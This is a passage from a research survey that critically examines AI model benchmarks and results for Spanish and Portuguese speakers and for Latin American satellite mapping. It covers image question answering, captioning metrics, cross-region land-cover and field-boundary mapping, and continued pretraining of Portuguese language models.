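Each score has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points. Spain leads the average of the six Spanish-speaking Latin American countries by 14 points for the smaller model and 16 for the larger, which is too much to be chance. Language can't explain the gap, since all seven sets are in Spanish, but the difficulty of the questions could. Romero and colleagues warn that comparisons between countries may be unfair because contributors in some countries wrote simple questions about what a thing is, while others asked for deeper knowledge. That may be why Mexico, by far the largest of these countries after Brazil, is near the bottom. As with LatamQA, scores from local people would help, but CVQA has none.

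The results also depend on how researchers run the test. In the table, LLaVA 1.5 7B scores 57.4% on the Brazilian questions in Portuguese, 6 points higher than Romero and colleagues report for the same model and questions. Removing the four answer choices had a larger effect, lowering the model's average in English from 49.6% to 30%.

Models from late 2026 will score much higher than LLaVA 1.5, but some of them may have trained on CVQA, which has been public since 2024.

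### Captions by Brazilians and captions from English

Describing a picture tests both how well a model writes and what it recognizes. *Brazilian Portuguese Image Captioning with Transformers* (Bromonschenkel, Paixão and colleagues, 2026) uses Flickr30K, a collection of about 31,000 photographs with five captions each. Of its two Portuguese versions, Google Translate produced one from the English captions, and native speakers of Brazilian Portuguese wrote the other while looking at the photographs.

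They trained nine small captioning models on each version and tested them on both. The CIDEr-D scores below are for the best model overall and measure how closely a caption's wording matches the reference captions.

| Trained on | Tested on native captions | Tested on translated captions |
|---|---|---|
| Native captions | 63.8 | 47.5 |
| Translated captions | 48.3 | 66.7 |

A model trained on translated captions loses about 15 points when scored against captions written by Brazilians, and a model trained on native captions loses 19 when scored against translations. The first drop alone is therefore weak evidence that translation is a poor substitute for native text. The two sets of captions evidently differ in style, and each model has learned the style it saw. Some of that difference may have nothing to do with translation, because the Brazilians wrote their captions from the photographs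 and may have mentioned other details. Translating a new set of English captions in the same way would show how much of the difference is unrelated to translation.

### Why two kinds of measure disagree

Bromonschenkel and colleagues also tested general models not trained on these captions. One was ViTucano, which belongs to Brazil's Tucano family and has versions with 1.5 and 2.9 billion parameters. The scores here use the native captions as references.

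| Model | CIDEr-D | BLEU-4 | CLIP-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViTucano 2B | 52.5 | 16.5 | 56.3 |
| ViTucano 1B | 51.5 | 16.2 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 34.9 | 9.8 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0 | 8.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.4 | 9.0 | 61.3 |

ViTucano beats GPT-4o easily on the first two measures, and GPT-4o wins on the third.

CIDEr-D and BLEU-4 are word-overlap measures. They never look at the picture. BLEU-4 checks what share of a caption's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words also appear in the references:

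BLEU-4 = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of pairs, and so on. The penalty lowers the score of captions that are too short. Suppose the only reference is *Três pessoas estão sentadas em um banco de madeira* ("Three people are sitting on a wooden bench"). If a model writes the same sentence without *de madeira*, every run of words matches and only the length penalty lowers the score, to 0.75. A model that writes *Um trio descansa num assento de madeira* ("A trio is resting on a wooden seat") describes the scene just as well but gets 0, because no run of three words matches. Averaging over many captions and using five references reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. CIDEr-D is similar but gives more weight to unusual words.

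CLIP-Score ignores the references. A model like CLIP turns the picture into one list of numbers (a vector) and the caption into another, and the score rises with their similarity:

similarity = (image vector · caption vector) / (length of image vector × length of caption vector)

The similarity is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction. The version in this study uses a model adapted to Portuguese.

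GPT-4o scores poorly on word overlap largely because of its style. Its captions average more than 20 words, while the Brazilian references average 13 and ViTucano's captions 14 to 16. About nine words in each GPT-4o caption don't appear in the reference, compared with five for ViTucano. The prompt allowed up to 25 words, so GPT-4o lost points for captions that followed its instructions. Longer captions can also describe more of the picture, which probably helps on CLIP-Score.

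CLIP-Score inherits the biases of the model that computes it. CLIP-type models are also not very sensitive to word order, so clumsy Portuguese with the right nouns could score well. In one example, a small model wrote *Três meninos grelhando carne* ("Three boys grilling meat") for a photograph of four people, and the caption's CLIP-Score was high relative to its scores on the word-overlap measures.

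ViTucano's captions are thus more like the Brazilian volunteers' captions, while GPT-4o's probably fit the pictures better. Human raters would be needed to determine which ones Brazilian readers prefer.

### Translated image tests in European Portuguese

AMALIA's developers added an image encoder to their model and trained the combined model to answer questions about pictures. In *AMALIA-VL*, Glória-Silva, Cardeira and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to translate 18 benchmarks because they knew of no image test for pt-PT. The benchmarks cover general questions, charts, scanned documents, captions and mathematics. They compared AMALIA-VL with 15 open models of similar size.

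The final version of AMALIA-VL averaged 55.1, eighth among the 16 models. Qwen 3.5 9B came first with 65.2. AMALIA-VL had the highest average of the four models with a fully open language model and public image training data, but it was well behind the overall leaders in mathematics and general knowledge.

The average depends partly on answer format. One benchmark asks for the coordinates of an object, and Qwen3-VL 8B scored 0.2 on it because it gave them on the wrong scale. On its usual scale it scored 88.3, which would raise its average from 57.9 to 62.8 and move it from fifth place to second.

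Glória-Silva and colleagues see captions as the strongest case for training in European Portuguese, because a caption needs a full sentence, while most of the other tests accept a word or a letter. On the captioning benchmark COCO, AMALIA-VL scored 49.7 and the best rival scored 36.5. But the researchers mark COCO as "held-in", which apparently means that they used it while developing the model. On the other captioning benchmark, which is not marked this way, AMALIA-VL scored 10.7, behind Qwen 3.5 (13.5) and Qwen3-VL (12.2). Its advantage in captions may therefore be much smaller than the COCO result suggests.

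General models also tend to slip into Brazilian Portuguese when they describe a picture, as they do in text. Glória-Silva and colleagues give examples of this but don't score it, and a one-word answer would rarely reveal it. Their training data give a rough idea of the scale. They had a Google model write 4.8 million questions and answers about pictures for pt-PT training, and their filters for Brazilian Portuguese removed a quarter of them, though some may have been removed by mistake.

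Translating only the question can also create errors. Many of the pictures contain English text, and AMALIA-VL sometimes translated a word it was supposed to copy, answering *Barco* where the picture showed "Boat". This error comes from the language mismatch between the picture and the question, so it would not occur when a Portuguese user asks about a photograph of a Portuguese sign.

A machine-translated image test keeps its original pictures, so it can measure how well a model follows instructions in Portuguese but not how well it knows Portugal. The developers trained AMALIA-VL on about 95,000 examples about Portuguese heritage, mainly from Wikipedia and an official register of traditional foods, but none of the 18 benchmarks measures whether this training worked. That would need photographs and questions from Portugal, collected as in CVQA, which covers 30 countries but not Portugal.

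## Satellite maps beyond the regions the models were trained on

Vision models do worse on ordinary photographs from some regions partly because their training collections contain few pictures of those places. Satellite images are much more evenly available. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph nearly all land about every five days, and anyone can download the pictures for free. But many regions lack labels, which are records of what is on the ground at each spot. A model therefore often learns from labeled places in Europe or the United States and then maps Brazil, where it can do much worse than its published score suggests.

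### How a model makes a map

A satellite image is a grid of pixels, each covering 10 by 10 meters in the sharpest Sentinel-2 bands. The satellites record infrared light as well as visible colors, which helps because healthy plants reflect infrared strongly. The model takes a square of pixels, often 256 on each side, and estimates the probability of each land cover class for every pixel, such as 70% forest, 20% shrubland and 10% cropland. Software then gives each pixel its most probable class and joins the squares into a map.

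To map individual fields, Robinson, Muhawenayo and colleagues (2026), in *The first global agricultural field boundary map at 10 m resolution*, classified each pixel as field interior, field boundary or background, and treated each patch of touching interior pixels as one field. The boundary class keeps neighboring fields from merging. They ran the model over the world's land and mapped 1.62 billion fields for 2024.

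Many recent systems start from a geospatial foundation model, which learns from unlabeled satellite images, for example by filling in hidden parts. A much smaller model then learns the actual task from labels. Google DeepMind publishes the output of its model AlphaEarth as embeddings, with 64 numbers for every 10-meter pixel and every year since 2017, so users don't have to process any images. The review *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that foundation models don't consistently beat models trained directly on labels, and that none leads on every task.

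### Where the labels come from

Robinson and colleagues trained their model on field outlines from *Fields of The World* (Kerner, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024). Some outlines come from farmers' reports, and others from people who drew them on sharp satellite images or walked around the fields with a GPS device. Good government registers exist mainly in Europe, so 17 of the 24 countries in the collection are European. Brazil is the only Latin American country, and its outlines are incomplete.

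Labels for buildings and roads often come from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-drawn world map that is most complete where there are many volunteers. Field outlines are harder to collect this way. Robinson and colleagues argue that untrained volunteers can't draw them reliably, because labelers must know the local crop calendar and tell crops from pasture, orchards and fallow land.

An existing map is a cheaper source of labels. *M3LEO* (2024), a collection of satellite data for training models, takes its land-cover labels from the European Space Agency's WorldCover map, which independent checks found to be about 75% accurate. A model trained on such a map also learns the map's errors, and a test against the same map counts those errors as correct.

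### Overlap between the predicted and the true area

Researchers often score a map by intersection over union, or IoU, which compares the area that the model marked with the true area:

IoU = area in both / area in at least one of them

Suppose a field measures 10 by 10 pixels, which is one hectare, and the model draws it correctly except that the whole outline is one pixel too far east. The two shapes share 90 pixels and together cover 110, so the IoU is 90/110 = 0.82. A perfect outline gets 1 and one with no overlap gets 0. The same one-pixel error matters much more for small fields:

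| Field | Shared pixels | Combined pixels | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 pixels (0.09 hectares) | 6 | 12 | 0.50 |
| 10 × 10 pixels (1 hectare) | 90 | 110 | 0.82 |
| 100 × 100 pixels (100 hectares) | 9,900 | 10,100 | 0.98 |

Kerner and colleagues count a field as found if its IoU reaches 0.5. Their model found 58% of the fields in France, which average 5.7 hectares, but only 20% of those in Slovenia, which average 0.64 hectares. The labeled Brazilian fields are large, so a high score is easier to get there than on the small farms of highland Peru or Guatemala.

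Many of the studies below instead report F1, the score that ClinicalBr used for lists of diagnoses and tests. For pixels, either score can be calculated from the other, since IoU = F1 / (2 − F1). An F1 of 0.80 is an IoU of 0.67, so the same map looks worse in IoU than in F1.

### Why accuracy falls in a new region

Models tell crops apart largely by when they turn green. In the American Midwest, maize is greenest in July or August. In central Brazil, many farmers sow maize right after harvesting soybeans, and it is greenest around April, when a Midwestern field is still bare. Robinson and colleagues partly addressed this by choosing the image dates for each area from a calendar of local planting and harvest times, but their calendar covers only wheat and maize.

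The Cerrado, the savanna of central Brazil, mixes grass, shrubs and scattered trees, and much of it turns brown in the dry season. A model that learned "forest" from closed-canopy European woods has no obvious class for it. Natural grassland can also look much like planted pasture, and telling them apart is important for monitoring land clearing.

Clouds are a particular problem in the Amazon, where they can hide the ground for weeks. *Identification of Deforestation Areas in the Amazon Rainforest Using Change Detection Models* (2025) lists them among the main difficulties in detecting deforestation. Radar satellites can image the ground through clouds, but many models use only optical images. In cities, building materials and street layouts differ from those in the training regions, as in Rio's brick favelas.

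### An early test between continents

*Model Generalization in Deep Learning Applications for Land Cover Mapping* (Hu, Robinson and Dilkina, 2021) measured how much accuracy a land cover model loses on a continent it wasn't trained on. The experiment dates from 2020, before today's foundation models, and its figures are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers used 252 Sentinel-2 scenes from around the world, 19 of them in South America. For each continent, they trained a model on 80% of its scenes and tested it on the remaining 20% and on every other continent. Each model sorted pixels into eight classes, such as dense forest, shrubland and urban land.

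| Continent | Trained there, tested in South America | Trained in South America, tested there |
|---|---|---|
| South America | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| North America | 65.8% | 58.3% |
| Africa | 58.9% | 51.6% |
| Europe | 58.8% | 57.8% |
| Asia | 53.6% | 50.2% |
| Australia | 51.8% | 44.6% |

Models trained on other continents averaged 57.8% in South America, 18 points below the model trained there. This was the highest average that models from elsewhere reached on any continent, compared with 53% in Europe and North America and 45% in Australia.

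The size of the gap is uncertain. The 75.7% score comes from only about four scenes, and Hu and colleagues also used those scenes to decide when to stop training, which tends to raise the score. The labels came from an American satellite map that is about 81% accurate and has cells 500 meters wide. Each cell covers 2,500 Sentinel-2 pixels, so a farm and a strip of riverside forest could share one label.

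Hu and colleagues also grouped the images by their average brightness in each band, and found that South American landscapes were most like African ones. They suggest that this similarity explains which models transfer well, but in South America the model trained in Africa did no better than the European one and 7 points worse than the North American one.

### Random splits and regions left out of training

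Most published scores come from a random split, in which researchers cut their images into tiles and set some aside at random for testing. Neighboring tiles often show the same farm or forest in the same weather. If 80% of the tiles go into training, only about one test tile in 400,000 (0.2⁸) has none of its eight neighbors there. The model can then do well by recognizing the area, which it can't do in a new country.

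Kerner and colleagues reduced this effect by assigning whole three-by-three blocks of tiles, each tile about 1.5 kilometers wide, to either training or testing. Tiles on the edge of a test block can still touch training tiles, so only the center tile is fully separated. Researchers can also leave an empty buffer around the test area, or keep an entire country or continent out of training. Stricter tests can change how models compare as well as their scores. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) reports in its title that such buffers shrink the lead of embeddings over ordinary Sentinel data.

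Butsko, Van Tricht and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World*, show how large the effect can be for WorldCereal, a crop-mapping system funded by the European Space Agency. They fine-tuned Presto, a small foundation model, and compared its F1 on a random split with that on countries left out of training.

| Task | Random split | Countries left out |
|---|---|---|
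| Cropland or other land | 0.861 | 0.829 |
| Type of crop | 0.809 | 0.650 |

The models transferred well to new regions when recognizing cropland, but not when telling crops apart. Crop-type scores also varied widely between countries. Presto scored 0.745 in Brazil without any Brazilian labels, the highest of the nine countries with a published score, compared with 0.516 in Spain and 0.437 in Mozambique. A conventional model without pretraining scored 0.563 in Brazil, so Presto's pretraining seems to have helped considerably. But the Brazilian sample has only about 900 points. If they are mostly soybeans and maize, which Presto generally recognizes well, the high score may not reflect how well it recognizes Brazil's other crops.

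Argentina was one of the countries left out of the training data for the cropland test. Presto scored 0.910 there, and WorldCereal's existing model scored 0.745. Pretraining explains little of this gain, since a conventional model using the same image series scored 0.896.

The table's two columns cover different places, so part of the drop may occur because crops in the omitted countries are harder to tell apart. A cleaner design tests every model on the same region and changes only the training data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Temporal Geospatial Foundation Models Improve Global Above-Ground Biomass Estimation* (Sialelli, Scheibenreif and colleagues, 2026) did this for biomass, the weight of living vegetation above ground, which indicates how much carbon a forest stores. The reference values came from a NASA laser instrument in orbit. The table shows the typical error in South America in tonnes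 per hectare, so lower is better.

| Training data | AlphaEarth embeddings | Ordinary satellite data |
|---|---|---|
| Other continents only | 32.1 | 42.4 |
| South America only | 25.6 | 28.9 |
| All continents | 25.6 | 27.8 |

Without South American labels, the error was 25% higher with AlphaEarth embeddings and 53% higher with ordinary satellite data than when training covered all continents. With AlphaEarth, training on South American labels alone worked as well as training on labels from everywhere. But AlphaEarth doesn't always do better than ordinary data in a new region. In South Asia, without local labels, its error was 99, against 79 for ordinary data.

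In this test, "South America" means French Guiana and Paraguay. It excludes the Brazilian Amazon and the Andes, whose forests these two places may not represent. Sialelli and colleagues cite less favorable results from elsewhere in the region. In tropical Andean forests, Rojas-Lucero and colleagues (2026) found foundation models less accurate than conventional measures of greenness, though over a small area and with simple prediction models. In Brazil, a fine-tuned foundation model did slightly worse than a model trained from scratch, but fine-tuning adjusted far fewer parameters. *Fine-tuning of Geospatial Foundation Models for Aboveground Biomass Estimation* (2024) describes an experiment of this kind, with labels from three Brazilian eco-regions.

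The sharpest loss occurred when crop-mapping models were moved between the United States and India. *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping* (Goyal, Sar and colleagues, 2026) found that in American counties left out of training, models using AlphaEarth reached an F1 of 0.82, against 0.37 to 0.45 for those using simpler measurements. Between the two countries, the AlphaEarth models kept only 16% to 28% of their accuracy, while models based on simple seasonal greenness measurements kept 60% to 93%.

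The experimental setup may explain part of this collapse. For India, Goyal and colleagues averaged the embeddings over squares of 2.56 hectares, about 17 times the size of the median field, so most of each square was neighboring land. Each embedding also covers one calendar year, but the Indian crops grew from late 2020 to April 2021. Large Brazilian soybean farms would avoid the first problem, but the second could affect them too, because their growing season also spans two calendar years.

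Goyal and colleagues also found that labels from 50 local fields per crop gave better results alone than combined with labels from the other country (F1 of 0.64 against 0.50 in one experiment and 0.97 against 0.92 in the other). A small local survey may therefore be more useful than a large foreign one, but nobody seems to have repeated this with Latin American fields.

Predicting crop yields is harder still. *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (2026) tested this in sub-Saharan Africa. The typical error was 1,527 to 1,664 kilograms per hectare with random splits and 1,850 to 1,910 when the test country was left out of training. With the test country left out, all nine combinations of data and model did worse than guessing the test fields' average yield for every field.

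### Favelas in Rio de Janeiro

*Mapping Rio de Janeiro's favelas* compares pretraining a network on satellite images with pretraining it on a much larger collection of ordinary pictures. The researchers divided the city into tiles 150 meters wide. Using official outlines from Brazil's statistics agency, they labeled a tile as favela if favelas covered at least 70% of it, and as non-favela if they covered none of it. They left out the tiles in between, along with industrial zones and tiles less than half built up.

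The study compared three pretrained networks. CROMA was trained on more than a million pairs of Sentinel radar and optical images. The other two were general image networks, one trained on 142 million ordinary pictures and the other on ImageNet. Each network turned a tile into a list of numbers, and a conventional classifier learned from those numbers to separate the two kinds of tile.

| Network | Precision | Recall | F1 |
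|---|---|---|---|
| CROMA | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| General network, 142 million pictures | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| General network, ImageNet | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

(Precision is the share of tiles marked as favela that really are, and recall is the share of favela tiles that the model found.)

The researchers conclude that pretraining on specialized data works better than pretraining on a larger, general collection. The result is consistent with that, but the networks also received different images. CROMA used Sentinel data, while the general networks got only the red, green and blue channels of a sharper image from the French Pléiades satellites. CROMA's lead may therefore come partly from the extra kinds of light it received. Giving all three networks the same three colors would separate the effect of pretraining from that of the extra light.

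The test was also easier than mapping the city, because the original data had about 30 non-favela tiles for each favela tile and the researchers balanced the two classes before testing. With a precision and recall of 0.81 on balanced data, CROMA wrongly marks about 19% of non-favela tiles as favela. At the original ratio, for each favela tile in the data, it would make 0.81 correct detections and 30 × 0.19 = 5.7 false alarms, so only about one marked tile in eight would be favela. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the model would miss more favelas.

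Because the split was random and a large favela covers many adjacent tiles, the classifier could learn from one part of a favela and be tested on the next block. The researchers suggest that the networks could work for informal settlements elsewhere, but they tested no other city. The statistics agency also maps favelas in Recife and São Paulo, so a classifier trained in Rio could be tested there.

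An older benchmark gives even less reason to trust general models on Brazilian satellite images. In *SATIN*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2023) tested vision-language models, without extra training, on 27 collections of aerial and satellite images. Only two collections come from South America, one of coffee-growing areas with two classes and one of Cerrado vegetation with four. The best model overall scored 52% across the benchmark but 31% on these two. Guessing would score about 35%, the geometric mean of 50% and 25%, if all classes were equally common. However, both collections show infrared light as red, so the models may have failed because of the unusual colors rather than the location. Models from 2026 may also do much better.

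### Pretraining on South American images

In *Pretrain Where?*, Kaur, Purohit and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining images from elsewhere transfer poorly, as labels from elsewhere may. They pretrained the same model seven times on about 700,000 images. Six versions used images from only one continent each, and the seventh used equal numbers from every continent. The researchers measured how well each version served as a starting point for tasks such as classifying urban scenes, estimating population and mapping land cover.

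The model pretrained on images of Europe did best, followed by the ones pretrained on North America and South America. On the scene-classification task, the European model scored 33%, the South American one 27%, the mixed one 23% and the African one 15%. The European model also did best on tests limited to other continents, so matching the pretraining images to the test region didn't help.

The most likely reason is variety within each image. Of the kinds of diversity Kaur and colleagues measured, only the spread of pixel values within images was strongly related to performance. An image of European countryside may contain a village, a wood and several crops, whereas an image of the Amazon may show only trees. It is less clear why an even mix of all continents did worse than South America alone.

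These results all come from one type of model. When Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on the scene task, the European version scored only 4 points higher than the South American one (66% against 62%), with a spread of 2 to 3 points in each score. Still, a project that wants better maps of Brazil would probably gain more from labeling Brazilian land than from collecting unlabeled Brazilian images for pretraining.

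### Field boundaries in Brazil, Mexico and the Azores

Robinson and colleagues report that the global field map has a recall of 0.970 in Brazil, the highest of the countries they tested, so it covers 97% of the labeled field area there. High recall alone is weak evidence of quality, because a map that marked all of Brazil as farmland would have a recall of 1.

The Brazilian labels can't be used to measure precision, the share of the area marked as field that really is field, because they outline only some of the fields. Land outside the outlines may be forest or an unlabeled soybean farm. The comparison also uses the same set of outlines from which the training samples came, so it isn't a test on unseen land. *Fields of the Planet* (2026), which uses sharper commercial images, has the same problem with partial labels, and one of its scores is unavailable for Brazil.

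Robinson and colleagues also trained a model to estimate how far users can trust the map in each 500-meter cell. They tested it by leaving out one country at a time and measuring how often a cell with real fields got a higher confidence score than a cell without any. The average was 0.84, and Brazil had the lowest figure, 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Incomplete labels may have lowered Brazil's figure, but the confidence scores are evidently a poor guide there.

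The field map also leaves out pasture, orchards and other permanent crops by design. It therefore omits much of Brazil's farmland, because pasture covers far more of the country than annual crops do. It also omits coffee and oranges, which are major exports.

The only labels for Portugal came from two islands in the Azores, where the model found no fields. Robinson and colleagues excluded the country from their averages because the sample of 5,040 outlines was small. The result cannot be extended to the mainland, where farming looks quite different, but it shows that a model trained mainly on Europe can fail completely in part of Europe.

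*PRUE* (2026), which introduces the model behind the global map, includes complete field maps of Mexico for 2023 and 2024. For each country, it reports the area, the cost, and the number and size of the fields, but not the accuracy. The training data includes no North American country. It also lacks terraced highland farms, which matters for the Andes. In Zambia, where farms are also small, the model tended to split single fields into clusters of tiny pieces. In highland Ethiopia, the default confidence filter deleted every field, although the unfiltered map showed real ones. The unfiltered map is therefore the better starting point for Andean terraces, though it is likely to show fields in fragments.

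### Brazil's own maps as a yardstick

Brazil has better reference maps than most countries. Its space agency measures clear-cutting in the Amazon every year through its PRODES program. MapBiomas, a network of institutions that began work in 2015, publishes yearly land-cover maps of the country's six biomes, large natural regions such as the Amazon and the Cerrado. According to *ForestEyes Project* (2022), MapBiomas also checks deforestation alerts from other systems against daily images at 3-meter resolution.

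In *Identification of Deforestation Areas*, the researchers trained networks on pairs of images from the American satellite Landsat 8, with PRODES outlines as labels. They describe their scores as competitive with earlier work, but say direct comparison is quite limited because each study uses its own data. They suggest testing in the Cerrado next.

*Learning Woody Clearing With Loss Alignment for Zero-Shot Regrowth and Woody Segmentation* (2026) uses MapBiomas alerts to test a model outside the area it was developed for. The researchers chose six Sentinel-2 scenes across Brazil and compared the model's output with the alerts dated between the earlier and later images. They scored Global Forest Change, a worldwide map of tree-cover loss, on the same scenes. Because that map reports by year, they accepted clearing from either the current or the previous year, so that a difference in dates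 wouldn't lower its score.

This is a fairer test than most, though six scenes cover less than 1% of Brazil. The reference is also biased, because MapBiomas starts from alerts from other systems. Clearing that all of them missed isn't in the reference, so a correct detection of it counts as a false alarm. One of those systems, GLAD, comes from the same American research group as Global Forest Change and also uses Landsat, so the two may miss the same clearings. That would make Global Forest Change look better than it is.

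MapBiomas maps also contain errors. *Characterizing Brazilian Atlantic Forest Restoration Outcomes with Geospatial AlphaEarth Embeddings* (2026) plots the embeddings of reference points from these maps. Points of the same class mostly formed clusters, but some lay closer to another class's cluster, and the researchers concluded that MapBiomas had mislabeled them. This is an easy way to find points that may be mislabeled, but a person still has to check each one, since an unusual forest can also have unusual embeddings.

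Comparing the global maps with MapBiomas is also difficult because they use different classes. Google's Dynamic World sorts land into nine classes, according to *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (2023). MapBiomas separates natural grassland from pasture, whereas WorldCover puts both under "grassland". If a farmer replaces natural grassland with pasture, WorldCover can be right in both years and still show no change. A comparison would have to merge the two MapBiomas classes, which would hide this difference.

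*Local vs. Global* (2024) had to match classes to compare a locally trained model with three global maps, and dropped several that had no counterpart. According to its title, local models deliver higher-quality maps, but the case isn't Latin American.

### Tests that are still missing

No published study appears to compare the main global land-cover maps with MapBiomas in all six Brazilian biomes using human-checked reference points. Such a test would show whether the global maps are less accurate in the Cerrado than in the Amazon, as might be expected from the Cerrado's mixed vegetation.

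The precision of the field map would be easier to measure because it requires no complete set of labels. Someone who knows Brazilian farming could look at a random sample of the mapped fields and count how many are real. A sample of 400 fields would give a margin of error of at most 5 percentage points. Sampling the Cerrado, the semi-arid northeast and the small farms of the south separately would show where precision is lowest.

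It would also help to know how quickly accuracy falls with distance from the nearest label. *A Generalizable and Accessible Approach to Machine Learning with Global Satellite Imagery* (Rolf, Proctor and colleagues, 2020) tested this in the United States by dividing the country into a checkerboard, training on the black squares and testing on the white ones. The test was repeated with squares from half a degree to 16 degrees wide. In South America, a 16-degree square could contain both Andean terraces and Amazon forest, so accuracy might fall faster there than in the United States.

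The Rio study classifies whole tiles and doesn't outline buildings, so it can't show whether a model separates houses that share walls, as many favela houses do. Scores for building outlines in individual Latin American countries are hard to find, and a single regional average could hide large differences between dense hillside settlements and planned suburbs.

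## Experiments that add regional data to an existing model

Sialelli and colleagues could measure what South American labels add to a biomass map because they kept the test region fixed and changed only the training data. The closest equivalent for language models is to test a model, train it further on regional text and test it again. Both versions have the same design and starting parameters, so apart from measurement noise, any change in the score must come from the extra training. These comparisons are the closest thing to a causal test of whether missing data explains the gaps. However, they rarely include a control model trained for just as long on other text, which would show how much of the gain comes from longer training alone.

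### How continued pretraining works

*The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025) describes continued pretraining as a cheaper option than training a new model from random parameters. It usually goes like this:

1. Developers choose a base model whose parameters are public, preferably the version from before it learned to chat.
2. They collect and clean text in the target language and split it into tokens, usually with the base model's own vocabulary.
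3. They train the model on this text, often for billions of tokens.
4. If the model is meant to answer questions, they fine-tune it on examples of good answers.

The third step is the same as the original pretraining, except for the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Developers usually lower this rate almost to zero by the end of pretraining. More training at that rate would hardly change the model, so they raise it and then gradually lower it again.

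Raising the rate also creates the main risk. The parameters that now have to store Portuguese already store English, arithmetic and programming, and large adjustments can overwrite them. The loss of old abilities during new training is called catastrophic forgetting. The usual protection is replay, which means mixing in text like that from which the base model learned. If r is the share of replayed text, the algorithm reduces

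total error = (1 − r) × error on new text + r × error on old text

When r is 0, a model can lose its English without affecting the total. A larger r protects the old abilities but leaves room for fewer new tokens.

Replay seems to work, within limits. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* tested it on Llama-type models with 100 billion tokens per language and found more stable learning without forgetting. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer* (2024) argues that replay can't fully prevent forgetting, especially when developers don't know what data the base model was trained on. Developers adapting Llama mostly lack this information. According to *What Carries Forward?* (2026), Meta disclosed that about 8% of Llama 3.1's training mix was multilingual, but not each language's share. By contrast, AMALIA's developers,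 Simplício and colleagues, could include EuroLLM's original mixture of European languages, mathematics and code in their own training.

The measure developers watch most closely, how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, can also miss forgetting. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) found that leaving English out of the training data made no difference to this measure. But the models trained without English soon became worse at learning a task from examples in the prompt, which hurt their performance in the new language too. English text may therefore be worth including even for a model that will only answer in Portuguese.

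The type of text also matters. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes a Southeast Asian model whose training relied less on general web pages than on questions with answers, worked reasoning, code and translated sentence pairs. The goal was to improve the base model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, in the region's languages without losing its reasoning and programming skills.

### Three Portuguese models and their starting points

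In PoETa v2, Almeida and colleagues compared three Portuguese models with the models they started from. The table gives the scores on the whole benchmark and the change on the BIG-Bench tasks that exist in both languages, all in NPM points.

| Base model | Adapted model | Portuguese tokens added | Before | After | Change on Portuguese tasks | Change on English tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
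| Llama 1 7B | Sabiá 7B | 10 billion | 19.9 | 32.4 | +12.3 | +1.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Curió 7B | 100 billion | 29.5 | 34.8 | +1.6 | −2.5 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | Curió 1.1B | 100 billion | 10.2 | 14.7 | +7.3 | +3.0 |

(For Curió 1.1B, Almeida and colleagues also give 150 billion tokens in one place.)

Sabiá 7B gained 12.5 points overall from a tenth of the text that gave the Curió models about 5 points each. It gained more because its base model, Llama 1, had been trained on very little Portuguese, so the first few billion tokens made a large difference. The gap between its English score and its lower Portuguese score shrank from 13.3 points to 2.0. The English score hardly changed, so longer training in general can't account for the improvement. Of all the comparisons in Portuguese, this one shows most directly that a shortage of text can cause a language gap.

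Llama 2's training data included some Portuguese, though the amount is unclear. In the Curió-Edu paper, Almeida and colleagues put it at 0.05%, or about 10 billion tokens, but 0.05% of Llama 2's 2 trillion training tokens is 1 billion. Llama 2 7B did almost equally well in the two languages before any extra training, so Curió 7B had little language gap to close. Curió 7B stopped improving after about 80 billion tokens of extra training.

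The size of a gain is a poor guide to how good the resulting model is. Sabiá 7B gained the most because it started from a low score, and it still finished behind Curió 7B. All these base models date from 2023 or early 2024, and newer ones were very likely trained on much more Portuguese. Starting from a 2026 model will probably give a gain closer to Curió 7B's than to Sabiá 7B's, except in areas where the base model is still weak, such as European Portuguese for AMALIA or federal law for Sabiá-4.

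Curió 1.1B improved by 3 points in English even though its extra training text was all Portuguese. Its base model, TinyLlama, is very small, and more training in any language may have helped it. Subtracting the English gain from the Portuguese gain leaves about 4 points specific to Portuguese. The same subtraction also gives about 4 points for Curió 7B, but more than half of that comes from a loss in English, which suggests mild forgetting.

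### Categories that fell

An average over 44 tasks can hide losses in some of them. PoETa v2 groups its tasks by the skills they need, and these are the changes in six of the groups:

| Category | Sabiá 7B | Curió 7B | Curió 1.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | +19.4 | +10.9 | −1.8 |
| Common sense | +16.0 | +8.2 | +7.2 |
| Reasoning | +8.8 | +4.2 | +15.9 |
| General knowledge | +7.5 | +2.3 | −8.4 |
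| Code | +19.2 | −2.8 | −6.8 |
| Mathematics | +19.2 | −2.6 | +5.8 |

(Sabiá's gains in code and mathematics are identical to two decimals in the original table, so one of them may be a copying error.)

Curió 7B got slightly worse at code and mathematics and much better at tasks about Brazil. This is roughly what forgetting would produce, since its further training used only Portuguese text, with no English or code mixed in. The losses in code and mathematics are under 3 points and could be noise on their own, but they are consistent with the drop in its English score.

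Curió 7B gained 10.9 points on Brazilian tasks, twice its average gain. This may be the best sign that Portuguese text supplies local knowledge as well as language skills. But the category includes both Brazilian usage and facts about the country, so the two effects can't be separated. Sabiá's improvement is even less specific to Brazil, because it gained almost as much on common-sense tasks as on Brazilian ones.

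Curió 1.1B did worse on Brazilian tasks after training on 100 billion tokens of Portuguese. A model this small may be unable to learn many more facts without losing others. But its scores in several categories are close to what random guessing would produce (its NPM on exams is below zero), and differences between models at that level mean little.

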